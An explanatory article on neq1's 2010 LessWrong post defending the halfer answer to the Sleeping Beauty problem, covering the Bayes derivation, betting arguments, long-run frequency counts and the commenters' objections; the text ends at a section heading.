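# neq1's 2010 argument on LessWrong that Sleeping Beauty should answer one half

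## The 2010 post and its case for one half

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a thought experiment in probability in which a woman loses her memory between awakenings and has to say how strongly she believes that a coin landed Heads. The philosopher Adam Elga made the problem widely known in 2000 with a short paper in which he argued for 1/3. David Lewis defended 1/2 in a 2001 reply, and the dispute continues. In May 2010 neq1, a user of the rationality community website LessWrong, defended Lewis's answer in a post titled "Beauty quips, 'I'd shut up and multiply!'". "Shut up and multiply" is a LessWrong slogan that means doing the calculation instead of trusting your feelings. The post drew more than 350 comments, many of them hostile.

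### The problem and its two answers

On Sunday the experimenters give Beauty a drug that puts her to sleep, then toss a fair coin once. If it lands Heads, they wake and interview her on Monday, and the experiment ends. If it lands Tails, they wake and interview her on Monday, give her a second dose, and wake and interview her again on Tuesday. The drug erases her memory of any earlier awakening, and nothing around her reveals the day, but she knows all the rules. In each interview they ask only for her current credence that the coin landed Heads.

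Credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A run is one complete performance of the experiment, including its single coin toss. An awakening is each time Beauty wakes and answers. A run has one awakening if the coin lands Heads and two if it lands Tails.

A halfer says that Beauty should answer 1/2. The coin is fair, and she knew on Sunday that she would wake and face the question whichever way it fell, so finding herself awake gives her no reason to change her credence. A thirder says 1/3, because Beauty could be in any of three awakenings (Monday after Heads, Monday after Tails, Tuesday after Tails), she cannot tell them apart, and only one of them follows Heads. Elga argued that the three are equally likely because she has no reason to favour either day if the coin fell Tails, and no reason to favour Heads or Tails if the day is Monday. Lewis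 answered that she receives no evidence that bears on the coin, so her credence should not change.

### neq1's derivation

neq1 thought the problem easy, and thought that people had made it hard by starting from intuition. The comparison was with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host (who knows where the prize is) opens a losing door among the other two, and the contestant may switch. Many people feel sure that switching makes no difference. It wins two times in three, and the probability taught in a first statistics course is enough to show it. neq1 hoped that the laws of probability would dispose of 1/3 in the same way.

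If the coin fell Heads, Beauty is certain to wake at least once. If it fell Tails, she is also certain to wake at least once. When she does wake, the amnesia prevents her from knowing anything more than that she has woken at least once. Write W for that event, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

P(Heads | W) = P(W | Heads) × P(Heads) / [P(W | Heads) × P(Heads) + P(W | Tails) × P(Tails)]

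= (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/2

An event that was certain to happen whether the coin landed Heads or Tails is not evidence for either. The formula does not include the number of awakenings after Tails, so the answer would still be 1/2 if there were a million of them.

The arithmetic is indisputable, but the argument depends entirely on the claim that "at least once" is everything Beauty knows. The comparison with Monty Hall fails here, because people who fully accept Bayes' rule can still disagree about which inputs she should use. The commenter Roko warned that the simple Bayes calculations were not the hard part. Vladimir_Nesov said the difficulty was in choosing the probability space, the list of distinct possibilities among which the probability is divided.

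neq1 also drew a probability tree for an arbitrary awakening. The first fork is the coin, with 1/2 on each branch. On the Heads branch the day must be Monday. On the Tails branch it could be Monday or Tuesday, and since Beauty cannot distinguish them, each gets half of that branch.

| Where Beauty might be | neq1's tree | The thirder's assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
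| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Halfers and thirders both give the two Tails awakenings equal credence. They disagree about whether Monday after Heads deserves more credence than Monday after Tails. In the post, neq1 said that it does, and therefore thought thirders were mistaken to treat all three cases as equal.

Some readers took the tree to show the experiment's schedule. Jonathan_Graehl objected that after Tails the experimenters always wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, and asked why those branches carried 1/2. neq1 answered that the tree describes how matters look to Beauty when she wakes, and told mattnewport, who also called the tree incorrect, that two awakenings cannot happen at the same time. This is a fair defence of the tree as a picture of the halfer's view, but it adds little to the argument for that view. The 1/2 at the first fork is the chance of Heads before anyone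 wakes her, and the dispute is about whether that probability should change when she wakes. Vladimir_Nesov, who also opposed the 1/3 answer, objected that Monday and Tuesday after Tails belong to the same course of events, so the tree should not show them as rival possibilities; a person who rules out Tuesday on Monday will be living through Tuesday a day later. neq1 agreed that the two could count as a single event with probability 1/2, but kept the split because it seemed more intuitive.

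neq1 extended the post twice. The addition of 9 May 2010 described what neq1 held to be the right way to repeat an awakening, along with a bet that pays only once in a run, and the addition of 10 May attacked the ratio of awakenings that thirders use. In a comment neq1 explained that proving 1/2 had not been the main purpose. The post was meant to show how easily people become confident of a wrong answer in probability. By neq1's own account 1/3 had made some sense at first, on reading Wikipedia. What bothered neq1 was being unable to derive it from the laws of probability, and the case for 1/2 came out of a long spell of work on that difficulty.

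### What Beauty learns by waking

The comments soon turned to the weak point in neq1's argument. byrnema had offered a Bayes calculation that gave 1/3, and neq1 replied with the calculation above. thomblake explained that the two differed because neq1 used "awakened" to mean "awakened at all", and that the real disagreement was with people who doubt that this is all Beauty knows when she wakes.

neq1's reason for equating "I am awake now" with "I wake at least once" was the amnesia. A first awakening and a second feel the same and carry the same information, so Beauty must give the same answer on both, and she could have worked out that answer on Sunday. If waking brought news, neq1 argued, her answers would differ between Heads and Tails. There is something to this. Ordinarily a person who knows today what she will believe tomorrow, and who expects no surprises in between, has no reason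 to wait before believing it. A thirder has to hold that Beauty is an exception: she says 1/2 on Sunday while knowing for certain that she will say 1/3 on Monday.

PhilGoetz thought that the story itself refuted neq1. If the question were only how likely Heads is given that Beauty wakes at least once, the storyteller could have left out the amnesia, so PhilGoetz concluded that the question is about being awake now. But the halfer's argument needs the amnesia as much as the thirder's does. Without the drug, as Morendil pointed out, Beauty would remember on Tuesday that somebody had interviewed her the day before, and she would know that the coin had fallen Tails. On Monday she would remember no interview, and so would know the day. Her evidence is limited to having woken at least once only if she cannot tell a first awakening from a second.

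Jack argued that the toss is one event at a fixed time and everybody gives Heads 1/2 beforehand, so anyone who answers 1/3 must name the information Beauty has acquired since. timtyler, the most persistent thirder in the thread, conceded that she learns nothing on waking, but held that she adjusts earlier, when the rules tell her that she will face the question more often after Tails. Jack asked in disbelief whether she would then say 1/3 before the experiment had begun. In reply, timtyler appealed to the word "now" in the interview question, comparing Beauty to a prisoner in a lead-lined box who changes his answer to "is it night outside now?" as the hours pass, though he learns nothing new. Jack answered that the prisoner's question concerns a different moment each time, whereas Beauty's is always about the same toss. He later added that the details of an experiment cannot alter the outcome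 of a fair coin toss, so hearing them gives her no reason to change her answer either.

Jack had the slightly better argument in that exchange, though timtyler's position was close to one that Elga had defended more carefully. Elga accepted that Beauty gets no new information in the usual sense, but he argued that her position changes. On Sunday she knows what day it is. When she wakes she does not, and the day is now relevant to how the coin fell. Bayes' rule, as neq1 used it, does not address whether such a change can shift her credence about the coin.

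Others tried to answer Jack's challenge directly. Morendil, who changed sides more than once, wrote out a table of the coin, the day, and whether Beauty is awake. One of its cells is Tuesday after Heads, when she is asleep. Morningstar gave the same account in the comments on *Conditioning on Observers* (Morningstar 2010), a reply post of 11 May that sided with the thirders. On this account, each of the four combinations of coin and day has probability 1/4 before Beauty considers that she is awake. She learns from waking that it is not Tuesday after Heads. The other three combinations remain equally likely, so each rises to 1/3.

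Sniffnoy raised the natural objection that a Beauty who has just woken cannot have been giving any probability to being asleep. If being asleep was never a possibility for her, waking does not rule out any possibility.

Morendil compared Beauty with an outside observer who knows the rules but has lost track of whether it is Monday or Tuesday, and who then hears that an interview took place that day. The observer should move to 1/3 for heads, since one of the four combinations of coin and day includes no interview. Morendil saw no reason to treat Beauty differently. A halfer can reply that the observer might have heard that Beauty slept all day, while Beauty could never have found that out about herself. The rules of probability don't settle whether this difference matters.

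neq1 also had a formal version of the complaint. If waking is an event W in the ordinary sense, the chance of Heads must equal P(Heads | W) × P(W), plus a second term that is zero because Beauty never fails to wake. Put in 1/2 for Heads and the thirder's 1/3 for Heads given W, and P(W) comes out at 3/2, which no probability can be. neq1 called this proof that 1/3 is wrong. Morningstar accepted the figure and read it differently: 3/2 is the expected number of awakenings in a run, and "waking" is not an event that happens at most once. The calculation does show that a thirder cannot treat waking as a plain yes-or-no event. It does not show that a thirder has to. The commenter Unknowns gave the halfer's position its shortest form, saying that after Tails Beauty is not more likely to face the question, she merely faces it more often.

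### The same argument about existence

Unknowns linked the problem to a larger dispute, comparing the inference from waking to Tails with the inference from "I exist" to "there are probably many people". The second inference is known as the self-indication assumption, the principle that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. The LessWrong wiki entry *Self-Indication Assumption*, which credits the definition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates it with a coin that creates one observer on Heads and two on Tails. Someone who reasons as if drawn at random from these three possible observers will give Heads 1/3. The statistician Radford Neal, whose argument from a bet neq1 had criticised in the post, wrote in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that Sleeping Beauty arguably shows that one should accept the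 assumption.

neq1 rejected the inference with an example about lightning. Suppose that we want to know whether lightning often strikes people. If we pick one person in advance, watch for a year, and lightning strikes that person, we have good evidence that strikes are common. If instead we watch everybody and hear of only one victim, with no word about the rest, we have learned next to nothing, because there was nearly certain to be a victim somewhere. neq1 put "somebody exists to ask the question" in the second class.

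The example was a reply to AlephNeil, who had imagined ten sleepers, of whom one wakes after Heads and all ten wake after Tails. It fits that case badly, because each sleeper had a nine-in-ten chance of not waking if the coin landed Heads, and so learns something by waking, whether or not anyone wrote down a name beforehand. It fits Beauty better, since she was going to wake either way. A halfer about Beauty can therefore consistently hold that the ten sleepers should favour Tails when they wake, but must decide separately whether coming into existence is more like their case or Beauty's.

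### How LessWrong received it

One commenter asked why the post's score was only about 1 when it had started so much serious discussion. The user thomblake suspected that readers disliked its tone, especially the implication that people who answer 1/3 are doing something basically stupid.

Jack ran a poll in the thread under Morningstar's reply, posting each answer as a comment for people to vote up. By October 2025 "one-third" had a score of 20 and "one-half" a score of 3. The result was much closer on whether the question has a single answer, with 14 for "not ambiguous" and 11 for the view that it can reasonably yield either number. These are karma scores, upvotes less downvotes, so they don't show how many people voted for each answer. mattnewport alleged early on that someone was rigging the vote, while cupholder, who had seen votes fail to register, blamed the software. An earlier tally,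 quoted elsewhere on the site, was 12 to 4. Some tampering could have reversed the 14 to 11 result without overturning the lead for one-third.

PhilGoetz found it depressing that people who had studied such problems for years were doing worse than chance on a small one with a definite answer. neq1 agreed that the failure was alarming and said that it was the reason for the post, but each of them thought the other's answer was the wrong one.

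PhilGoetz developed the complaint into a separate post about whether a group can become more accurate by deferring to members who have been right before. The simulated people in the post's model answer yes-or-no problems, estimate one another's reliability from how often they agree, and revise their answers accordingly. PhilGoetz spread their true accuracy evenly around one half, so none of them can tell whether they are a genius or a crackpot. A comment under the post was headed "The Sleeping Beauty Challenge". Its writer, evidently neq1, offered to make the best case for 1/2, more briefly than in "my original post", if a thirder would do the same for 1/3. The writer thought that a community of aspiring rationalists could come close to consensus.

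## What a bet at each awakening shows about belief

The bets people will take on a claim can show how strongly they believe it. Someone who will risk $3 to win $2 on Tails, and who cares only about the money, should think Tails is more than 60% likely. Neal's argument, which neq1 quoted, applies this idea to Beauty.

### The bet and neq1's answer

At every awakening the experimenters offer Beauty a bet that wins her $2 if the coin landed Tails and costs her $3 if it landed Heads, and she knows they will always offer it. They settle this per-awakening bet each time she wakes, so twice after Tails. If her credence in Heads is 1/2, she expects to lose $0.50 on a single bet (2 × 1/2 − 3 × 1/2 = −$0.50). If her credence is 1/3, she expects to gain about $0.33 (2 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 ≈ +$0.33).

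She profits by accepting. She bets once and loses $3 after Heads, but bets twice and wins a total of $4 after Tails, so her average gain is 1/2 × (−3) + 1/2 × 4 = $0.50 per run. Neal took this as support for 1/3.

neq1 accepted the arithmetic and agreed that Beauty should take the bet, but denied that this tells us her credence. She accepts because she knows that if the coin fell Tails she will win twice. neq1 compared this with a threat. Suppose that you have to guess how a coin landed, and that nothing happens if you wrongly guess Heads, but you get a punch in the stomach if you wrongly guess Tails. You will probably guess Heads, and nobody would conclude that you are certain of Heads.

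The punch makes one mistake more painful than the other, whereas Beauty's bets all have the same stakes. neq1 gave a closer comparison in an exchange with Emile under Morningstar's post. It was an ordinary bet on Heads, with no drugs, that you must make a second time if the coin lands Tails. You would want much better than even money, although you would still think Heads and Tails equally likely. In the same thread, cousin_it described a game in which you state the probability of Heads and he writes your number in a notebook, once after Heads and twice after Tails. If you care only about the accuracy of the entries, you should state a lower number than you believe.

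These examples show that accepting the bet does not prove a credence of 1/3. They do less to show that Beauty's credence is 1/2. Everyone agrees that the person in each example should have a credence of 1/2 in Heads, but people disagree about whether Beauty should too when she wakes.

### A bet that counts only the last answer

neq1 then offered a bet designed to catch the thirder. Beauty would lose $1.50 on Heads and win $1 on Tails. The experimenters ask at every awakening whether she accepts, but only her last answer in the run counts. After Tails that is Tuesday's answer, and they do not tell her that it is Tuesday. This is a per-run bet, since it pays only once however often she answers. If she always accepts, she loses on average: 1/2 × (−1.50) + 1/2 × 1 = −$0.25 per run. According to neq1, a Beauty whose credence in Heads was 1/3 would work out 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1.50 = +$0.17 and accept.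 Since accepting is a mistake, her credence cannot be 1/3.

It is odd to find neq1 arguing this way, having just refused to let anyone read Beauty's credence from the bets she ought to take. The calculation also leaves out something that she knows. If the coin fell Tails, there is only a 1/2 chance that the answer she is giving now is the one that counts. Morningstar gave a general formula for bets of this kind that includes this chance. With neq1's amounts it gives

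−1.50 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 = −$0.17

for each awakening, so the thirder declines. A run has one and a half awakenings on average, and one and a half times this loss is $0.25, exactly what accepting costs per run. Morningstar added that she could equally well split the payoff between the two Tails answers, crediting each with half.

Whether Beauty should accept a bet that may turn out to be void depends on how likely Heads is if the bet stands. Suppose the bet stands only if this is her last awakening. For a thirder, the last awakening is equally likely to be Monday after Heads or Tuesday after Tails. Heads therefore has probability 1/2 if the bet stands, and she should refuse to risk $1.50 to win $1. Her credence in Heads without that assumption is still 1/3.

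A thirder who forgets to make the allowance can do very badly. One commenter imagined replacing the coin with a twenty-sided die. If it shows 1, Beauty wakes 400 times, and otherwise she wakes once. She is asked whether to stake her $100,000 house, at treble or nothing, on the die having shown 1. A thirder would be about 95 per cent confident that it did, because 400 awakenings follow a 1 for every 19 that follow the other numbers. But she has only one house, and if she accepts the bet she will lose it in nineteen runs out of twenty. If she instead gives each of the 400 awakenings 1/400 of the weight, because all 400 answers concern the same house, the chance falls back to one in twenty and she refuses the bet.

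A halfer can also get both of the original bets right. She reasons that she will give the same answer at every awakening, so she values the two Tails answers together, as one policy. For Neal's bet that gives 1/2 × (−3) + 1/2 × 4 = +$0.50, and for neq1's it gives −$0.25, so she accepts the first and declines the second. But she cannot keep her credence of 1/2 and also halve the Tails side of a per-run bet, as a thirder does. A per-run bet that wins $1 on Heads and loses $1 on Tails is worth nothing on average, but a halfer who halved the Tails side would value it at 1/2 − 1/4 = +$0.25. She would even risk $1 to win 60 cents, and lose an average of 20 cents per run. The fault lies in combining 1/2 with that way of counting, though Morningstar treated it as a defect in the answer 1/2.

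The table gives the value that Beauty would put on accepting each bet.

| Credence in Heads | What she counts | Neal's bet | neq1's bet | Even-money per-run bet on Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Both Tails answers together | +$0.50 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| 1/2 | Her present answer only | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.25 |
| 1/3 | Both Tails answers together | +$1.67 | +$0.17 | −$0.33 |
| 1/3 | Her present answer only | +$0.33 | −$0.17 | $0 |
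| True average per run | | +$0.50 | −$0.25 | $0 |

The credences in the first and last rows always lead to the right choice. neq1's objection describes the thirder who counts both Tails answers together, and so counts the second awakening twice, in her credence and in the payoff.

The two ways of counting correspond to two rival theories of choice, causal and evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory values an act by what it causes, and Beauty's answer on Monday does not cause her answer on Tuesday. Evidential decision theory values an act by what she should expect if she performs it, and if she accepts the bet now, she should expect to accept it on the other day too. The 2008 blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* applies both theories to a bet that costs $40 and pays $100 on Heads. After Heads she gains $60 on either theory. After Tails her loss is $40 on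 the causal theory, which counts one bet, and $80 on the evidential theory, which counts two. A halfer therefore values the bet at +$10 on the causal theory and −$10 on the evidential one. The evidential figure is the true average, so a halfer who follows the causal theory will keep accepting a bet that loses money on average.

This gives the thirder a modest advantage. She can price each bet by what that bet will pay, while the halfer has to include winnings from another day, which her present answer does not cause. Someone who already favours causal decision theory therefore has a reason to prefer 1/3, but neither bet is a problem for a halfer who favours evidential decision theory.

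### Which bet measures belief?

Several commenters thought that neq1 had separated credence from betting so thoroughly that "credence" no longer meant anything. mattnewport took a probability to be the odds at which a person is indifferent between the two sides of a bet, and asked which bet Beauty should be indifferent about at 50:50. neq1 answered that it was a bet with one payout, because the question concerns her credence at an awakening. Morendil did not see why that implied a single payout. neq1 explained that the interviewer asks what Beauty believes right now, so a matching bet should not involve wagers on two different days.

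Emile made the same point with ticket prices. Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can buy a ticket that returns $60 if the coin landed Heads. She should pay no more than $20 for it. If Tails meant a thousand awakenings, she should pay no more than about 6 cents. Emile asked what it could mean to say her subjective probability was still 1/2. neq1 replied that betting can describe subjective probability, but that there are many ways to bet. That is true, but neq1 still needs a reason to prefer the bet that gives 1/2.

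neq1's reason was the word "now", which timtyler thought supported the opposite conclusion. If the question is what Beauty believes now, the bet should be settled immediately by whether the coin landed Heads, and nothing that happens later should cancel it. Robin Hanson agreed that a bet she can win, collect and spend at once is much more directly connected to her present state than one whose payment depends on other situations. I find this persuasive against neq1's last-answer rule, which requires the experimenters to discard one of her two answers.

 

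Settling each bet on the spot still leaves two settlements after Tails, and a halfer will still say that the second one explains why the bet is worth taking.

Jack tried to design a single bet that discards nothing. Before the experiment, Beauty bets $10 on Heads at even money with a prince. At any interview she may switch to Tails, but then she must stake $20 to win $10. She should never switch, and Jack took this to show that her credence stays at 1/2. timtyler objected that a bet can measure her belief at a particular moment only if it pays out on what she says then, since otherwise she has no incentive to say what she thinks.

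RobinZ raised a different problem with treating 1/3 as an ordinary probability. If Beauty bets $10 on Heads at each awakening, at odds that pay $20, she is equally likely to finish $20 up or $20 down. In an ordinary bet on a one-in-three chance at the same odds, she would finish $20 up a third of the time and $10 down otherwise. Both bets are fair, but a cautious person might accept one and refuse the other. RobinZ later decided that 1/3 was the better description of her credence, though not obviously so, and that she would need more than that number to make a decision.

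### Letting the payoff decide

Roko thought it futile to argue about the right probability before settling what Beauty would use it for. If she collects her winnings at each awakening and spends them at once on a chocolate bar, she does best to treat Tails as having probability 2/3. If the money goes into an account that pays her for only one win, after the experiment, she does best with 1/2. Roko considered the choice between the two numbers a debate about words. rwallace's rule was to count awakenings if the bet pays at each awakening, and to count the possible outcomes of the toss if it pays once at the end.

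Vladimir_Nesov rejected the rule because a number that wins bets need not be a probability. Vladimir_Nesov's analogy was a threat to shoot a puppy unless you say that 2 + 2 is 5. You should say it, but 2 + 2 is still 4. When rwallace replied that fractions are at least well defined once you have chosen what to count, Vladimir_Nesov answered that this does not make them probabilities. PhilGoetz also wanted anyone who proposes a payoff scheme to be able to justify it from the wording of the problem, not just by the answer it yields.

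The problem's wording mentions no payoff, and people care about some things that aren't bets. torekp imagined that the president will launch a nuclear war if and only if the coin lands Heads. When Beauty wakes and remembers this, torekp thought, her dread should be about halfway between what she would feel if war were certain and what she would feel if it were impossible. That seems right as a measure of how much she should care about the outcome, because there is only one war however often she wakes. But a thirder can still say that she should expect peace with probability 2/3 while she is awake, so the example depends on the reader already sharing the halfer's intuition.

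In November 2010 the LessWrong user ata devoted a separate post, *If a tree falls on Sleeping Beauty*, to the payoff reply. The title alludes to the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. The answer depends on what "sound" means, and ata held that "probability" is similarly ambiguous when one judgement may be scored more than once. In one version Beauty states her credence at each interview and receives a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true result. Under this rule, people normally do best by stating exactly what they believe. If the penalties from both Tails interviews are added together, Beauty's best answer is 1/3.

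ata still thought that the usual rules of probability gave 1/2, but said that a better reply to the interviewer would be "Why do you want to know?" If nobody is going to grade her answer, she can say whatever she likes, including "purple".

One of ata's cases involved no money. The interviewer tells Beauty how the coin landed and asks how surprised she is. ata said that Heads should surprise her no more than Tails, because she was certain to wake with these memories in either case. A commenter objected that if the boxer George Foreman were in your kitchen grilling bacon burgers, you would very probably wake to the smell of bacon, but you would still be astonished to learn that he was there. Surprise depends on how likely you thought something was before you heard it, so ata's verdict assumes a credence of 1/2, which it was not supposed to rely on.

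Other readers doubted that talk of payoffs is any clearer. One pointed out that "she gets $1 if she is correct" leaves open whether she can get it twice. Another quoted the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought betting too vulgar a foundation for probability and objected that this approach could give a well-posed question more than one right answer. For ata, the solution was to deny that the original question was well posed.

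Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) sets out a formal theory that tells Beauty what to do without giving her any credence on waking. At each awakening she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. To find the highest price she should pay, Armstrong uses only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, the fact that her waking selves will choose alike, and what she cares about.

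If all the profits go to one cause, she loses x after Heads and gains 2(1 − x) after Tails. Her expected gain is 1 − 3x/2, so she should pay up to £2/3. If she instead regards her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares about their average welfare, the average gain after Tails is 1 − x. Her expected gain is then 1/2 − x, so she should pay no more than £1/2. If she also averages over a large outside population, the most she should pay rises towards £2/3. Armstrong applies this calculation to her choice on waking by assuming that she can commit her later selves to a plan, provided that they remember it and share her preferences.

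A selfish Beauty could pay either price, depending on whom she counts as herself. Armstrong imagines two identical women, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist after Tails, but only one of them, equally likely to be either, exists after Heads. If Sleeping Beauty cares nothing for a world in which only Snow White exists, she ignores the loss in half of the Heads cases and should pay up to £2/3. If she cares about whichever woman exists after Heads, she should pay only up to £1/2.

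Armstrong also observed that an evidential decision theorist with the halfer's credence generally makes the same choices as a causal decision theorist with the thirder's, so nobody can work out Beauty's credence from her actions alone. He thought one of the strongest reasons to consider probability the wrong tool here was that betting arguments fail to separate the two answers. In the ordinary story, Beauty keeps the combined winnings from all her awakenings after the experiment, so she should pay up to £2/3 for the coupon, which agrees with Neal's argument. But the 1/2 in Armstrong's calculation is the probability that someone outside the experiment would give Heads, and a halfer needs a separate argument to show that it is also Beauty's credence on waking.

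## Counting awakenings over a thousand runs

The first argument for 1/3 that neq1 encountered was on Wikipedia, and it involves no bets. If the experiment is run 1,000 times, the coin lands Heads about 500 times and Tails about 500 times. Beauty wakes about 500 times on a Monday after Heads, 500 on a Monday after Tails and 500 on a Tuesday after Tails. Only about 500 of the 1,500 awakenings follow Heads, so by this reasoning she should say 1/3. *Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided*, a paper that defends 1/2, ranks this long-run frequency argument among the strongest for 1/3.

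neq1 agreed that only a third of the awakenings follow Heads, but denied that this is what the interviewer asks about.

### Two ways to repeat an awakening

neq1 thought that anyone who repeats an awakening 1,000 times should end up with 1,000 observations, not 1,500. The right way to repeat it, on this view, is to follow the probability tree from the original post, which gives 500, 250 and 250.

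| What goes into the count | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Total | Share after Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every awakening in 1,000 runs | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 | 1/3 |
| One awakening from each of 1,000 runs | 500 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 | 1/2 |

timtyler said that no sum would produce a 250. In fact it is easy to produce: take one awakening from each run, and after Tails choose Monday or Tuesday at random. Morningstar objected that 250 Tails Mondays and 250 Tails Tuesdays are what 250 Tails tosses would yield, so that neq1's coin must have landed Heads 500 times and Tails only 250. That would be right if both awakenings of each Tails run went into the count. neq1 leaves one of them out, so there are 500 Tails runs and the coin is fair.

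The difficulty is justifying the omission of one awakening from each Tails run. In the comments, neq1 described an experiment that would yield 500, 250 and 250 with nothing omitted. After Tails, the experimenters wake Beauty on Monday or on Tuesday, but never on both. Halfers and thirders would both say 1/2 there. In the actual experiment she wakes on the other day too, with the same evidence and the same question, and she can't know whether neq1's sample includes her current awakening. A halfer can ask in return why a run should count double because the experimenters woke her twice. Beauty can't use the arithmetic to choose between the two rows of the table, because it is correct in both.

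### Whether the ratio is a probability

On 10 May, neq1 added a more technical objection to the post. Suppose a quantity can be 1, 2 or 3, and you draw it n times independently. The three counts add up to n, and as n grows, the share of 1s approaches the probability of drawing a 1. The thirder's ratio looks similar, but its denominator, the total number of awakenings, depends on how the coin falls. In 1,000 runs, 400 Heads give 400 + 600 + 600 = 1,600 awakenings, while 550 Heads give 1,450. neq1 did not know what such a ratio would approach as the number of runs grew, but was sure it was not the probability of Heads given what Beauty knows.

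neq1 also complained that the three counts are not three separate quantities. In an ordinary three-way count with a known total, two of the numbers can vary before the third follows from them, which statisticians express by saying that there are two degrees of freedom. Here there is only one. Once you know how many of the 1,000 runs landed Heads, you know all three counts, and the two Tails counts are always equal. neq1 compared this to a survey of a population that is half male and half female, with one column for being male, one for being female and one for having ovaries. About a third of the ticks would be in the male column, yet a randomly chosen person is male with probability 1/2.

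Both points about the counts are correct, but the ratio still has a limit, and it is easy to find. Let h be the proportion of runs that land Heads. Then

heads / (heads + 2 × tails) = h / (h + 2(1 − h)) = h / (2 − h)

The tosses are independent, so by the law of large numbers h approaches 1/2 as the number of runs grows, and the ratio approaches (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3. With 400 Heads in 1,000 runs the ratio would be 0.25, and with 550 it would be 0.38, but such results are rare. About 95% of the time, 1,000 runs will give a ratio between 0.31 and 0.36. A million runs will almost always give one between 0.332 and 0.335.

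neq1 had also said that the events in the denominator are not mutually exclusive. The commenter kmccarty could not see why, since Heads excludes Tails and Monday excludes Tuesday. That is right: every awakening belongs to exactly one of the three kinds. What the awakenings lack is independence, because a Monday awakening after Tails guarantees a Tuesday one. The calculation above needs only the runs to be independent, and they are.

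Another commenter answered neq1 with a survey of their own. A researcher wants to know how many households on a street have a television, but mistakenly delivers two forms to each household with a television and one form to each household without. The share of returned forms that report a television is still a probability, the chance that a form drawn at random reports one, even though it is not the share of households that own a television. neq1 replied that Beauty has no duplicate form in front of her at an awakening, but then agreed that a ratio that includes duplicates can sometimes be a probability. The ovaries example works the same way, since a tick drawn at random from that survey has a one-in-three chance of being in the male column.

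By the end of a long exchange with kmccarty, neq1 accepted 1/3 as the correct long-run frequency and denied only that it was Beauty's credence. This is a much better position than the one in the post. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, considers it obvious that half of the weeks are Heads weeks and that a third of the awakenings fall in them. For Barlow, the difficulty is connecting either figure to Beauty's credence in a mathematically precise way.

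The commenter jimrandomh thought the whole discussion of sampling beside the point, because the probabilities come straight from the rules of the experiment and nobody has to estimate them. To show this, jimrandomh wrote the experiment as a short computer program. The program tosses a coin and then calls a function, which stands for Beauty's way of deciding, each time she wakes. To find her credence in Heads, take all the calls that come with the message "you just woke up", weight each by the number of times it is expected to occur in a run, and see what fraction lies on the Heads branch. There is half a call on average after Heads and one after Tails, so the fraction is 1/3. A last call tells her that the experiment is over. It comes once whichever way the coin fell, so the same method gives 1/2 there. (The program as posted has its branches the wrong way round and wakes her twice after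 Heads, but jimrandomh's answers are for the correct version.)

This resolves the complaint about a variable denominator, since both averages are known exactly. It gives a halfer no reason to switch, though, because weighting by the expected number of calls is the thirder's way of counting. A program that picked one call from each run would return 1/2.

### A long series and a single run

kmccarty tried to show that nothing depended on the amnesia, with a version that uses no drugs. Each night somebody looks at a coin that Beauty cannot see. If it shows Heads, they toss it again. If it shows Tails, they turn it over to Heads. Each morning she says how strongly she believes that the latest toss landed Heads, that the toss took place last night, and that the coin shows Heads now. A toss that lands Heads is the latest toss for one morning, and a toss that lands Tails is the latest for two, as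 in the original experiment.

This is a Markov chain, a process in which the chances for the next step depend only on the present state. There are three states a morning can be in:

- the coin landed Heads last night;
- the coin landed Tails last night;
- the coin landed Tails the night before, and somebody has since turned it over.

If the coin shows Heads, it is tossed again and is equally likely to land Heads or Tails. If it has just landed Tails, it is turned over to Heads the next night. In the long run, the coin therefore landed Heads the night before on a third of mornings, landed Tails on a third, and was turned over on a third. Beauty should give probability 1/3 to the latest toss having landed Heads, 2/3 to that toss having happened last night, and 2/3 to the coin showing Heads now. kmccarty gave 1/3 for the second of these, and neq1 agreed with all three of kmccarty's answers,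 so both made the same mistake. The correct 2/3 matches the thirder's credence that today is Monday.

neq1 accepted 1/3 for the latest toss in the long series but denied that this answer carried over to a single run. In a long series, Beauty can think of herself as waking on a day picked at random from many, but in a single run she is on either the Heads path or the Tails path, with probability 1/2 each, however many awakenings each path has. kmccarty saw no essential difference between the two cases, because in both the coin is fair, Beauty wakes once after Heads and twice after Tails, and she has the same information every time she wakes.

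neq1's distinction has an awkward consequence. Suppose that Beauty goes through two runs and cannot tell, when she wakes, which of them she is in. neq1's rule gives each possible series of tosses its ordinary probability, then divides that equally among the awakenings in the series. With two Heads, every awakening follows Heads. With one of each, one awakening in three does. With two Tails, none does. Her credence that the current run's coin landed Heads is

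1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 5/12

For ten runs the same rule gives about 0.35, and the answer approaches 1/3 as the number of runs grows. Her belief about one toss would depend on how many other runs she might be in, although the coins in those runs don't affect this toss.

AlephNeil had put a similar problem to neq1, in which a coin tossed each week decides whether you wake once that week, in the evening, or six times, always in the morning. The problem asks how likely it is to be morning when you wake, before you remember which day it is. neq1 said 1/2 for one week, but the same reasoning gives 19/28 for two weeks if someone tosses both coins in advance. AlephNeil asked how tossing the coins early could matter. neq1 answered that knowing you are somewhere in a two-week path is different information from knowing you are somewhere in a one-week path.

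thomblake suggested a way out, which was to divide credence equally among the weeks first, and only then among the awakenings within each week. A halfer who does this for Beauty can say 1/2 however many runs there are. But that halfer cannot also say 1/3 about the long series, as neq1 did.

### Ninety-nine per cent Heads, and a cancer test

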